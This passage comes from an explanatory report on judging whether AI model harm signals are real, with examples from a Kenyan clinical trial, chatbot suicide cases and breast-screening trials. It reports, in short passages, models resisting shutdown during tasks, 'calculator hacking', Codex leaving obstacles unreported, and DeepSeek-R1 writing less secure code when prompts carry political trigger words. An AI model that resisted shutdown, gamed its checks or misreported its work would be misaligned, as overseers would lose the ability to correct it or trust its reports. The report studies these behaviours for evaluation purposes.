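Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. When they corrected for those differences, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. Behaviour that depends on tools is particularly hard to simulate, because web pages and files change. In separate work on coding agents, they had another model imitate the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model had access to the original code and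 records of past responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

### Whether a simulation can clear a signal

The 27 comparisons give a rough idea of how reassuring it is when an evaluator replays conversations to check a harm signal and finds no increase. The simulation showed a rise in 11 comparisons, and the real rate rose in nine of those. It showed a fall in the other 16, but the real rate rose in five of those. In one of the five, the real rate of disallowed sexual content with GPT-5.2 rose substantially, from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns, while the simulated rate fell from 56.2 to 37.8.

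On this small record, a simulated fall multiplies the odds of a real increase by about 0.4. A signal with a 23% chance of being real would still have about an 11% chance after a simulated fall. In the earlier cost example, a retest was worthwhile for any signal with more than about a 5.5% chance, so the simulated fall would not justify dropping this signal.

The simulation must also be large enough to detect a change in the rate. At a rate of 2 per 100,000, 200,000 replayed conversations would contain about four harmful replies, and a doubling of the rate would raise that to about eight. Detecting a doubling reliably still takes 900,000 turns when the conversations are replayed. OpenAI warns that, at the scale of its experiments, the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

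Williams and colleagues also set a separate detection threshold of about 0.003% for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed, which applies to their audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They assumed that the audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times. At a rate of 0.00286%, a new kind would appear 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only one in 200 such samples. If there were up to ten new kinds at that rate, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%.

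The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour. If it is as sensitive as the researchers assumed, that is evidence against common new problems, but it doesn't show whether a known harm has doubled from 0.002% to 0.004%. Their evidence about sensitivity comes from one fairly common behaviour, calculator hacking, which an audit of replayed conversations would have found before GPT-5.1's release. The same simulation method later badly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would do it.

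An evaluator can check for this kind of error by replaying the old model on its own conversations. If the replay produces 2 cases per 100,000 turns when the real rate was 11, the replay is missing something about how the harm arises, and a low figure for the new model is weak evidence that its real rate is low. A larger sample would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the bias.

Outside evaluators can try a similar approach with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, collected in 2023 and 2024. Their predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat replays correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, which is better than guessing but much too weak to dismiss a harm signal.

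The most direct retest uses the new model's conversations after release. A developer can give the new model to a random half of users and keep the old one for the rest. With a million turns a day for each model, the 900,000 turns needed to detect a doubling would arrive within a day, though grading them would take longer. Users would face the possible harm during the test, so the test is reasonable for a small increase in rude replies, but not for deleted files or dangerous medical advice.

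## Finding out what caused the excess

Suppose the excess appears again in the retest, with 36 harmful turns in 900,000 from the new model and 18 in 900,000 from the old one. Chance is now a poor explanation (p ≈ 0.01 in the planned one-sided test). The evaluator can start looking for a cause, which involves three separate questions: whether the new system raised the rate of harm, which part of the system did so, and whether the system caused a particular harmful event.

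The retest measures only the rate of harm. The extra harm could come from the model itself, its standing instructions or a search tool it uses. The old model might also have failed in some of the same 36 conversations.

### What random assignment can answer

Researchers can test whether an AI tool raises the death rate by randomly choosing which clinicians get it. Sicker patients and weaker doctors are then equally likely to be in either group. If more patients die in the group with the tool, and the gap is too large to be explained by chance, the tool or something that came with it raised the rate. Comparing two models on the same prompts has much the same benefit.

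The trial measures a tool's average effect, so deaths prevented offset deaths caused. A tool that caused 12 deaths and prevented four would produce an excess of eight, as would a tool that caused eight and prevented none. The trial cannot distinguish them, although a developer would want to know that the first tool was saving some patients.

A trial of a tool also tests everything that comes with it. In the 2021 kidney trial, the pop-up alert gave doctors information, interrupted them, and may have led them to order more tests. If the extra deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals were real, any of these could have caused them. A third group of doctors who could look up the same information, but got no pop-up, would have separated the effect of the information from that of the interruption.

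Random assignment doesn't show what caused any particular death. Reviewers can judge the deaths one at a time, as they did in the Kenyan trial, but those judgments rest on clinical opinion and the randomization doesn't support them.

### The arithmetic of single cases

In the original test, the new model gave 10 harmful replies, compared with the two expected from the old model's record. About eight of the ten are therefore excess, but the counts can't be used to tell which eight, and all ten transcripts may look equally bad.

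The attributable fraction is the share of events that are excess. It equals (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the rate ratio (the rate with the new system divided by the rate without it). A rate ratio of 5 gives 4/5, or 80%, and a rate ratio of 1.2 gives 0.2/1.2, or about 17%.

These figures give the probability that the system caused any given event only if the rate ratio is free of bias, which usually requires a randomised comparison. The system must also never prevent an event that would otherwise have happened. If it does prevent some, it must have caused more events than the excess.

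| Rate ratio | Events seen | Events expected | Caused, if the system prevents none | Caused, if it prevents half of those expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 2 | 8 (80%) | 9 (90%) |
| 1.2 | 12 | 10 | 2 (17%) | 7 (58%) |

If the rate ratio is unbiased, the attributable fraction is therefore a minimum for the share of events the system caused. Even with a ratio of 1.2, the system could have caused most of the events if it also prevented many others. Similarly, the final count does not change if the system brings forward by a month some deaths that would have happened within the trial anyway.

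The fraction is also an average over all the cases. The new model may be much more likely to have caused an event in a 40-turn conversation than one in a single exchange, so the evaluator should use a rate ratio for similar conversations if there are enough data, which there often are not. The 95% interval for the original 10-against-2 result ran from about 1.1 to 47, which gives an attributable fraction anywhere from about 6% to 98%.

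Some US courts have treated a rate ratio of 2 as the point at which a product "more likely than not" caused a person's injury, because the attributable fraction then reaches 50%. A ratio above 2 supports that conclusion for a typical case if the ratio is unbiased, but a ratio below 2 doesn't show that the product probably wasn't the cause, because the true share of cases the product caused could be higher than the attributable fraction.

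### Which side of the comparison changed

A difference between two groups can arise because one got worse or the other got better. Doctors learned this with rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. The VIGOR trial, published in 2000, compared it with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis. About 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, versus 0.1% of those on naproxen.

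The trial had no placebo group, and its investigators suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. This was plausible because naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, but to explain the whole gap it would have had to prevent about three-quarters of heart attacks, more than aspirin prevents.

A later trial, APPROVe, tested whether rofecoxib could prevent growths in the bowel by comparing it with a placebo in 2,586 people. Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events occurred in 46 people on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. The rate ratio was 1.92 (95% interval 1.19 to 3.11). A placebo does not protect the heart, so this time the excess had to come from rofecoxib. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004.

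Naproxen may still have had some protective effect. The gap was larger in VIGOR than in APPROVe, but VIGOR used twice the dose and had different patients, so the two trials aren't enough to determine how much of VIGOR's gap each drug caused.

AI evaluators can usually add the missing comparison in a day by running a third model. OpenAI's August 2026 figures for self-harm conversations already include a third model. Sol complied with policy less often than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, but more often than the May version. The June update may have made an unusual improvement that Sol only partly shares. If so, engineers should look at what they did in June, and may find nothing wrong in Sol's training.

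### Rerunning a conversation

An evaluator can run the old and new models from the same point in a conversation. This is close to treating the same patient twice from the same starting point, once with an AI tool and once without, which nobody can do. Suppose a user's message drew a harmful reply from the new model. The evaluator restores the conversation up to and including that message and has each model reply 1,000 times. If the new model gives 50 harmful replies and the old one gives 10, the rate ratio for this conversation is 5.

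Rerunning the same conversation many times on both models gives strong evidence about whether the new model caused a particular bad reply. If the new model gives the harmful reply in 5% of runs and the old model in 1%, the 80% attributable fraction comes from that conversation rather than from an average over other people's. A few hundred runs per model are enough to distinguish those rates, so the test usually takes little compute. If neither model repeats the harmful reply in 1,000 runs, the reply is rare for both, and comparing them would take many more runs.

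The method works cleanly for only one reply. After that the conversations diverge, and the evaluator has to simulate what the user would have said next. For an agent that uses tools, the evaluator should also replay the recorded results of each search or command. Otherwise a change to a web page between runs could be mistaken for an effect of the model.

To find which part of the system is responsible, the evaluator changes one element at a time: the model version, the instructions, the tools or the wording of the request. Changing them only one at a time can mislead, however, because elements can interact. Suppose a developer released a new model and new instructions together, and reruns give these numbers of harmful replies per 1,000:

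| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 2 | 3 |
| New model | 3 | 12 |

Most of the harm requires the new model and the new instructions together, so the measured effect of each depends on which system the evaluator starts from. Changing only the model or only the instructions in the old system raises the count by one, and an evaluator who does this may conclude that neither matters much. An evaluator who instead starts from the new system and restores either the old model or the old instructions sees the count fall by nine, and may conclude that the restored element accounts for 90% of the excess. Both measurements are correct, but the shares add up to more than 100% because the harm that requires both changes is counted in each share.

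The evaluator can detect this only by testing every combination of the changes. Four elements with two versions each give 16 combinations, or 16,000 replies at 1,000 per combination. The evaluator should then confirm any suspect combination on fresh conversations, because some of the 16 will differ by chance.

### Insecure code and political words

In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike used reruns like these to examine DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with openly available weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves). The company combined each of 50 programming tasks with 121 versions of the model's instructions. The versions differed only in a phrase about the customer, such as "for a financial institution" or "based in Taiwan", which should not affect the code. CrowdStrike ran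 every combination five times, which produced 30,250 replies.

Vulnerable code appeared in 27.2% of the replies when the instructions said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, and in 19% when they had no such phrase. Lawfare objected that CrowdStrike might have picked out a particularly bad scenario, and a rough calculation supports this concern. Each version of the instructions had 250 replies, so 27.2% is 68 replies, compared with 47 or 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also came from 250 replies, the p-value is about 0.04, far above the Bonferroni cutoff of about 0.0004 for comparing 120 versions with a baseline.

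CrowdStrike has better evidence than this one scenario. It found significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Tibet, Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government bans. CrowdStrike should have published the rate for each of these, combined across the range of customers it appeared with, because those rates would be based on far more replies than the 250 for one scenario.

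The tests were more conclusive about the source of another behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for the Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning. DeepSeek's app might have filters that block such requests, but CrowdStrike ran the raw model without the app, so the refusals had to come from the weights. A simple way to rule out a component is to remove it and see whether the behaviour persists.

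Neither result establishes why the model behaves this way. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It favored the explanation that training the model to follow Chinese political rules had also taught it to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this association spread to its code. Another possibility is that the code in the training data that mentions these groups happens to be worse. Both explanations predict the same results when somebody changes a word in the instructions.

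To test whether a training step caused the excess, a developer would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in that step, then run the same tasks on both. Outsiders can't do this with DeepSeek-R1, but they could add similar political training to another open model and see whether its code gets worse.

Motives are even harder to infer than training causes. Some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down during a task, which could reflect self-preservation or confusion about which instruction takes priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting in one such test when the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* tested 13 models and found that resistance depended on how clear the instruction was and where it appeared. An evaluator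 who stopped after finding that a shutdown warning triggers resistance could easily have reported the wrong motive.

### Chatbots and suicide

Several families allege that a chatbot contributed to a relative's suicide, as Saltz and Leibowicz note in *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That is about 1.35 million people a week, based on the figure of 900 million users in Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

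OpenAI warns that this estimate may change materially, that such conversations are hard to detect, and that finding a useful share of them means accepting some false positives. The estimate indicates how many people a chatbot could help or harm, but even a perfect count would not measure its effect on them, because people in despair talk to whatever is available.

Deaths need a baseline too. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* reports that more than 720,000 people die by suicide each year, which is about 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide. At that rate, about 79,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users would die by suicide in a year, or about 1,500 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect. This is a rough guide, since users differ from the world's population in age and country. In the United States, about 49,000 people died by suicide in 2023. More than half of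 American adults say they have used a chatbot, so if users die by suicide at the ordinary rate, about 25,000 of these deaths a year would be among people who had used one.

With numbers this large, a few dozen reported cases can neither show an excess nor rule one out. If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 10%, about 7,900 more people would die each year, and the attributable fraction would be about 9%. A 10% decrease would mean about 7,900 fewer deaths a year. Both effects are large, but someone reading individual transcripts could not tell which one had occurred.

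### What case reports can establish

A transcript can show how a chatbot might contribute to a death. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, 2026) describes a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025 after exchanging more than 3,000 messages with ChatGPT about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT allegedly eventually gave him practical instructions. This suggests that safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer, which researchers can test with reruns.

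In October 2025, OpenAI tested two versions of GPT-5 in long conversations that asked for instructions for self-harm or suicide. The August version's responses got worse as the number of earlier messages increased, while the October version's stayed more stable. On a separate set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the October version complied with policy 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August version. Responses can therefore get worse as conversations get longer, and developers can reduce this problem, whatever its effect on the number of deaths.

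Reruns can also show whether a reply in a particular case was typical of the model and whether another version would have given it, but not whether the person would have lived had the reply been different. Suicide usually has several causes, and more than one may have been necessary, as with the new model and the new instructions. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient with psychosis whose doctors judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

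Collections of cases have the same weakness as single cases, because people report them when they already suspect a chatbot. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports of mental health harm. In 44.9% of them, the person was suspected of having a mental illness for the first time. That share is alarming, but it doesn't measure how often this happens among users.

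Health records avoid some of this selection. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of psychiatric records in a Danish region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Among about 54,000 patients, the researchers found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse, and six of these cases mainly involved suicidality or self-harm. They also found 32 patients who seemed to use chatbots constructively, for company or to understand their condition. Staff had not routinely asked patients about chatbots, so neither number is a rate, and the difference between them is meaningless.

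Stuff (2026) compares the situation to thalidomide, where reports of birth defects came before formal studies confirmed the danger. The comparison is a good reason to take case reports seriously, but it leaves out that the limb defects thalidomide caused were otherwise very rare, so even a small cluster stood out. Suicide is common enough that thousands of extra deaths could go unnoticed. US suicides rose by about 5% between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a chatbot effect of that size would be hard to tell apart from ordinary variation in national totals.

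### What group studies have found

Several surveys have found more distress among people who use chatbots. In a survey of 20,847 US adults, those who used chatbots daily for personal reasons were more likely to have at least moderate symptoms of depression, according to MyChesCo's *Daily AI Chatbot Use Linked to Higher Rates of Depression, Study Finds*. HealthDay's *One-Third Of Young Adults Have Used AI Chatbots For Mental Health Help* (2026) reports that among 1,500 Americans aged 18 to 24, serious depressive symptoms were 2.2 times as common in those who had recently asked a chatbot for mental health advice.

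Depression is an obvious reason to ask for advice, so this association would exist even if chatbots were harmless. It could also create a false signal in data on deaths. Suppose 44% of users and 20% of non-users are depressed, which matches the ratio of 2.2, and depression multiplies the suicide rate by ten. Even if the chatbot had no effect, users would die by suicide about 1.8 times as often as non-users, and the estimated attributable fraction would be 44% instead of zero.

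Following people over time helps to show whether AI use or poor mental health came first. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026) reviews one such study of Chinese adolescents. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health afterwards. This is some evidence against a large average effect on mood, but weak evidence about suicide, which could increase among a few vulnerable people without changing the average.

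Randomised trials would be more convincing, but *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) notes that few studies compare using a chatbot with not using one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an exception, in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The chats had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a purpose-built app on students over a semester, and loneliness fell faster among those who had the app.

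Neither trial could have detected an effect on suicide, because at ordinary rates the chance of even one suicide among 183 people in 21 days is about one in 1,000. Results from a purpose-built app also may not apply to the general chatbots that most people in crisis use, which were not designed for therapy.

### A study that would help

Morrin proposes that clinicians report suspected cases in a standard way, that patients be invited to donate their transcripts, and that researchers link those transcripts to health records of self-harm and hospital admissions. This would supply the missing denominators, but only if people with no apparent harm also donate transcripts. It would not solve the problem that distress leads people to chatbots.

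Developers could deal with that problem by randomising the order in which users receive a safety update. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced undesirable responses about self-harm and suicide by 65%. If such responses cause harm, people who get a similar update a few weeks early should have fewer episodes of self-harm during those weeks than people who get it later. Companies often release updates gradually, so nobody would wait longer than usual.

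A one-week delay for a random half of 900 million users probably wouldn't be enough to detect an effect on suicides. It would give about 1,500 suicides to compare, and detecting a 20% difference takes about 750, but the true difference would probably be much smaller. If only a tenth of the people who died had discussed suicide with the chatbot, a 20% effect on them would change the total by 2%, and detecting that would take about 63,000 deaths. Extra stroke deaths are hard to detect in a count of all deaths for the same reason.

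The study should therefore focus on people who had discussed suicide with the chatbot before the update, so that the update could not affect who was included. It should also count hospital treatment for self-harm, which is much more common than suicide. Developers cannot match their users to hospital records on their own, and conversations about suicide are very private. The study would therefore need users' consent, a country with good linked health data, and researchers independent of the developer to hold the records. Users who consent may differ from those who don't, but it would still be fair to compare participants who got the update early with those who got it late.

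## Closing a signal and reporting it

Many follow-ups end with a result that is not statistically significant, which is not enough on its own to close the signal. Axelsson (2025) warns in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* that such a result does not show that two treatments are equal. An evaluator who wants to say that a new system is no worse has to show that any increase in harm is below a stated limit.

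The non-inferiority margin is the largest increase in harm the evaluator would tolerate. The evaluator sets it before anyone sees the data, then calculates a 95% confidence interval for the increase and checks whether the interval's upper end is below the margin.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports one example, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening. The trial compared standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, with screening in which AI marked suspicious areas and decided whether one or two radiologists should read the scan. The main harm was interval cancers, cancers that a scan misses and that appear before the next screening round. Among about 106,000 women, there were 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

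The difference was not significant (p = 0.41), which by itself would be weak reassurance. But the researchers had set a margin of 20%, or a ratio of 1.20, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was just below it, at 1.18. If they had found the same rates in half as many women, the interval would have run from about 0.58 to 1.34. The difference would still not have been significant, but the researchers could not have ruled out that AI increased interval cancers by a third.

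Suppose the evaluator of the two chatbots sets a margin of 1.5, accepting up to a 50% increase in the rate of harmful replies. The old model's rate is 2 per 100,000 turns. The table shows four possible retest results.

| Turns per model | Harmful turns, new against old | Ratio (95% interval) | Significant? | Below the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900,000 | 18 against 18 | 1.0 (0.5 to 2.0) | No | No |
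| 5 million | 100 against 100 | 1.0 (0.75 to 1.3) | No | Yes |
| 5 million | 120 against 100 | 1.2 (0.9 to 1.6) | No | No |
| 50 million | 1,150 against 1,000 | 1.15 (1.06 to 1.25) | Yes | Yes |

Only one of the three non-significant results justifies closing the signal. In the last row, harm has almost certainly increased, but by less than the evaluator had agreed to tolerate. The evaluator can close that signal too, provided they report the 15% increase and do not describe the models as equally harmful.

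Showing that an increase is small takes a lot of data. If the two models are equally harmful, the evaluator needs about 190 harmful turns in total, or about 4.8 million turns per model, for an 80% chance of getting the upper limit below 1.5. Getting it below 1.2 would take about 24 million turns per model.

### Choosing the margin

A margin is useful only if it is chosen before the results are in, because an evaluator who sees an upper limit of 1.6 can always settle on 1.7. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* explains that researchers must set the margin while planning the trial and justify it from earlier studies or what matters to patients. Axelsson suggests asking how much worse the new treatment could be before its other advantages no longer made up for it.

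How large an increase is acceptable depends on the harm. In a service that handles a million turns a day, a 50% increase from 2 harmful replies per 100,000 turns means ten more each day. That may be tolerable for rude replies, but it would be very hard to defend for instructions on suicide. Stating the margin in absolute numbers makes this easier to see than stating it as a percentage.

Margins can also add up. Axelsson warns that a treatment can be non-inferior to its predecessor, which was non-inferior to the one before, and still be clearly worse than the original. This is another reason to compare each release with the same earlier model.

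Careless work makes this kind of test easier to pass, because anything that blurs the difference between the two arms pushes the ratio towards 1, which is the result the developer wants. In the earlier example of an unreliable grader, a model whose true harm rate had doubled got only 118 flags against 109. Those raw counts give a ratio of 1.08, with an interval from about 0.8 to 1.4, so the model would pass a margin of 1.5.

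### Grounds for closing a signal

An evaluator can close a signal as refuted if new data rule out an increase as large as the signal suggested. The malaria vaccine's meningitis signal met this standard in the pilot programme, although the upper limit of 1.5 left a smaller increase possible. The report should therefore give the upper limit as well as the verdict.

The evaluator can also close a signal by showing that an artefact, such as a grading error, produced it. The explanation has to pass a test that it could have failed. OpenAI suspected that a monitor was misjudging GPT-5.5, so it tested this explanation by rewriting the monitor's instructions, and the explanation failed. OpenAI also attributed the model's worse score on hate to translation requests, but it published no similar test of that explanation, so the signal should have stayed open.

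An upper limit below the margin is enough to close a signal, even if nobody knows what caused the original excess. If the harm is real and too large to tolerate, the evaluator can close the signal only after the developer has acted and a new test shows that the action worked. Even then, the instructions that OpenAI added to Codex could close the signal about unreported obstacles only for Codex users.

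A result that is "not significant" doesn't meet any of these conditions, and neither does a plausible story or the arrival of a newer model. If a developer replaces a model before finishing the follow-up, it should carry the signal over to the replacement, which probably shares much of the same training. A developer can reasonably release a model with an open signal, as long as it says so.

### The AI Consult trial in Kenya

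A large trial in Kenya shows how hard it can be to meet these conditions. It tested AI Consult, a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o for Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics. The tool reads what a clinician types into a patient's record and responds with green for no concerns, yellow for minor ones or red for critical ones. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

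The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians who did not know which arm a patient was in judged each reported event.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). Yet the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08, which suggests that the tool reduced failures. (For events this rare, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of rates.)

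The direction can reverse because the adjusted figure accounts for differences between clinics and clinical officers, and the two arms had very different mixes of clinics. At Zimmerman, the largest clinic, 1,088 patients were in the AI arm and 401 in the other. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, with or without the AI, that raises the AI arm's raw failure rate relative to the other arm's. The next table shows this effect with two clinics of roughly those sizes and invented failure rates.

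| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 8 of 600 (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 31 of 1,100 (2.8%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |

The AI arm's failure rate is a quarter lower at each clinic but higher overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic where failures were more common. Busy clinical officers can distort a raw total in the same way. If a few officers in the AI arm saw many patients and had high failure rates, their patients would dominate the total, while the adjusted analysis weights officers' results more equally.

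The adjusted figure is the better estimate, since the differences between clinics have nothing to do with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

How reassuring the result is depends on the adjustment. With a margin of 20%, the adjusted result would pass comfortably, because its upper limit is 1.08. The raw counts would fail, because they give an odds ratio of 1.08 with an interval from about 0.81 to 1.43, even before allowing for clustering. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures and set no margin for harm, so it cannot formally pass or fail.

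The trial may have missed some of the tool's effect, good or bad, because the arms differed less than intended. Clinical officers fully followed the tool's advice in only 19.5% of the 1,000 red alerts that an expert panel reviewed, and a configuration error briefly gave some officers in the comparison arm access to the tool.

### Deaths and hospital admissions

The figures for the most serious harms are much less informative. Fourteen patients in the AI arm died or went into hospital, compared with 17 in the other arm. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the tool could have prevented most of these events or nearly doubled them. Penda handles about 400,000 visits a year, according to an earlier study of the tool. If the trial's patients were typical, the interval would range from about 1,000 fewer deaths and admissions a year to almost 1,400 more.

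Missing patients add to the uncertainty. The researchers lost contact with 61 patients in the AI arm and 29 in the other. If patients dropped out independently, chance would produce a split that uneven in only about one in 1,000 trials, although one clinic with poor telephone records could also explain it. People who have died or are in hospital are harder to reach by telephone, so the missing patients may include some with unrecorded events. The comparison includes only 31 events, so a few more could change its direction. Hospital and death records for the 90 missing patients would be the most useful to check.

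The abstract says that AI assistance "was safe", but the discussion says that the lack of an observed difference "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence" and that the trial could not detect rare severe harms. The discussion is right, but many people will read only the abstract. A more accurate summary would be that the trial found no increase in deaths or admissions but could not rule out a near doubling.

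Two independent academics estimated that detecting modest differences in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. A rough calculation using the trial's event rate and its planning allowance for clustering is consistent with this. Ruling out a 50% increase in deaths and admissions would take about 85,000 patients, and ruling out a 20% increase would take more than 400,000. The researchers and their partners decided not to extend the trial because of the cost and logistics. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so finding enough visits would take only months, but following up the patients would be harder.

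### A difference explained afterwards

One result did reach statistical significance. Clinical officers with AI classed 1,447 of 2,904 patients (50%) as at risk of type 2 diabetes, compared with 1,578 of 2,896 (54%) without it (p = 0.023). This could mean that the tool led officers to overlook people who needed a test.

The researchers made nine comparisons of prescribing and common conditions and did not correct for multiple testing. If the tool had no effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 19% chance that at least one had a p-value this low. Chance is therefore a reasonable explanation, but Agweyu and colleagues think the tool may have identified people who already had diabetes, so that officers recorded them as diabetic rather than at risk.

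If that explanation is right, the AI arm should have about 135 more patients with established diabetes, because it had about 135 fewer at-risk patients than the other arm's rate would imply. That is nearly one in 20 of the patients assessed, so it should be easy to see in the records. The published figures show no such difference, with 32 patients diagnosed with diabetes in the AI arm and 33 in the other. But those figures may cover only new diagnoses, so the researchers would need to count existing ones too.

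If the extra patients are not there, physicians could apply the same risk criteria to a sample of records from each arm, without knowing which arm a record came from. More overlooked patients in the AI arm would point to a real harm. The signal remains open until someone runs these checks. The researchers plan to release the trial's data within a year of publication, which should let other people run them.

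### What a verdict of "no causal link" can establish

The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, of which 27 were hospital admissions and six were deaths. Independent reviewers found that the tool had caused none of them. Such a review can catch obvious cases, such as a patient reacting badly to a dangerous drug that the tool recommended and the officer prescribed. Finding no such case among 33 is some evidence that harm of this kind is not common.

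Reviewers are much less likely to notice harm that looks like ordinary illness. An officer might stop worrying about a patient because the tool showed green, or might miss a symptom while dealing with an alert about something else. The record would then show only that the patient got worse. If the true odds ratio were 1.94, the tool would have caused about half of the AI arm's 14 deaths and admissions, but each might look unremarkable by itself. The trial's review of the tool's advice would not have found false reassurance either, because it covered only red alerts, 4.2% of which the panel judged unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

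Verdicts also depend on who makes them. Penda's own quality team audited 100 cases from an early version of the tool and found no unsafe advice in the 99 it could assess. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) reports a physician panel's review of 1,469 records from July to September 2024, before the version used in the trial. The panel found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), and 67 of these reached the final notes. At that rate, only about one in 3,000 audits of 99 cases would find no harmful advice. The tool may have changed between the two audits, but the reviewers probably also had different standards. The panel also found that in 118 records, the tool's advice led officers to remove a risk present in their first notes.

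Two deaths in an earlier study show how difficult these judgments are. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared patient visits to Penda's clinics with and without AI Consult available to the clinician, 39,849 visits in all. OpenAI funded the study and some of its employees co-wrote it. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Staff filed seven patient safety reports in the AI group and five in the other, and each group had one death.

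The patient who died without AI was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate. The tool ran silently for the comparison group, so the clinician could not see the several red alerts it had produced. The patient who died in the AI group was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. The tool had recommended oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing, but red alerts did not always appear on screen that early in the rollout, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. The reviewers judged that the alerts might have prevented both deaths if clinicians had seen and followed them. They found no report in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm.

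These judgments are plausible, but hindsight makes the alerts look more useful than they may have been. At the start of the study, the tool's first response was red in about 45% of visits, so a red alert before a death is not surprising. Reviewers would need to know how often patients with similar alerts recovered without any change in treatment. The distinction between causing harm and failing to prevent it is also less clear than it seems. A clinician who relies on red alerts may assume that nothing is wrong when none appears, so a display fault could contribute to a death even if the tool gave no bad advice.

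The safety reports probably missed many deaths as well. The later trial, which used telephone follow-up, recorded six deaths among fewer than 11,000 people. At that rate, the earlier study would have had more than 20, although its patients may have been healthier. The two deaths reported voluntarily are therefore very weak evidence of how many patients died in each group.

### What to report

Researchers often leave harms out of their publications. *CONSORT Harms 2022 statement, explanation, and elaboration* (Junqueira, Zorzela and colleagues, 2023), a guideline for medical trials, cites a finding that published reports of psychiatric drug trials omitted more than half of the deaths and suicides. It advises against the word "safe", which can suggest that a treatment has no harms. It also asks researchers to report every harm, even those they do not believe the treatment caused, because judgments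 about cause can be inconsistent.

Most of this applies to tests of AI models. AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds details that matter more for AI, such as the model's version and settings, how thoroughly people checked any automatic grader, and the evaluator's ties to the developer. It also covers material that evaluators should withhold, such as working jailbreaks or instructions for weapons. They can still publish the counts and share the withheld material with the developer or a government institute.

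A report on harm signals should include the following:

- Every harm the evaluator examined, including those with no events. If the report omits a result, it should give the reason and say where readers can find the data.
- The number of events and the number of opportunities for them in each arm, with exclusions and losses. Readers also need to know whether ten events means ten people or one person ten times.
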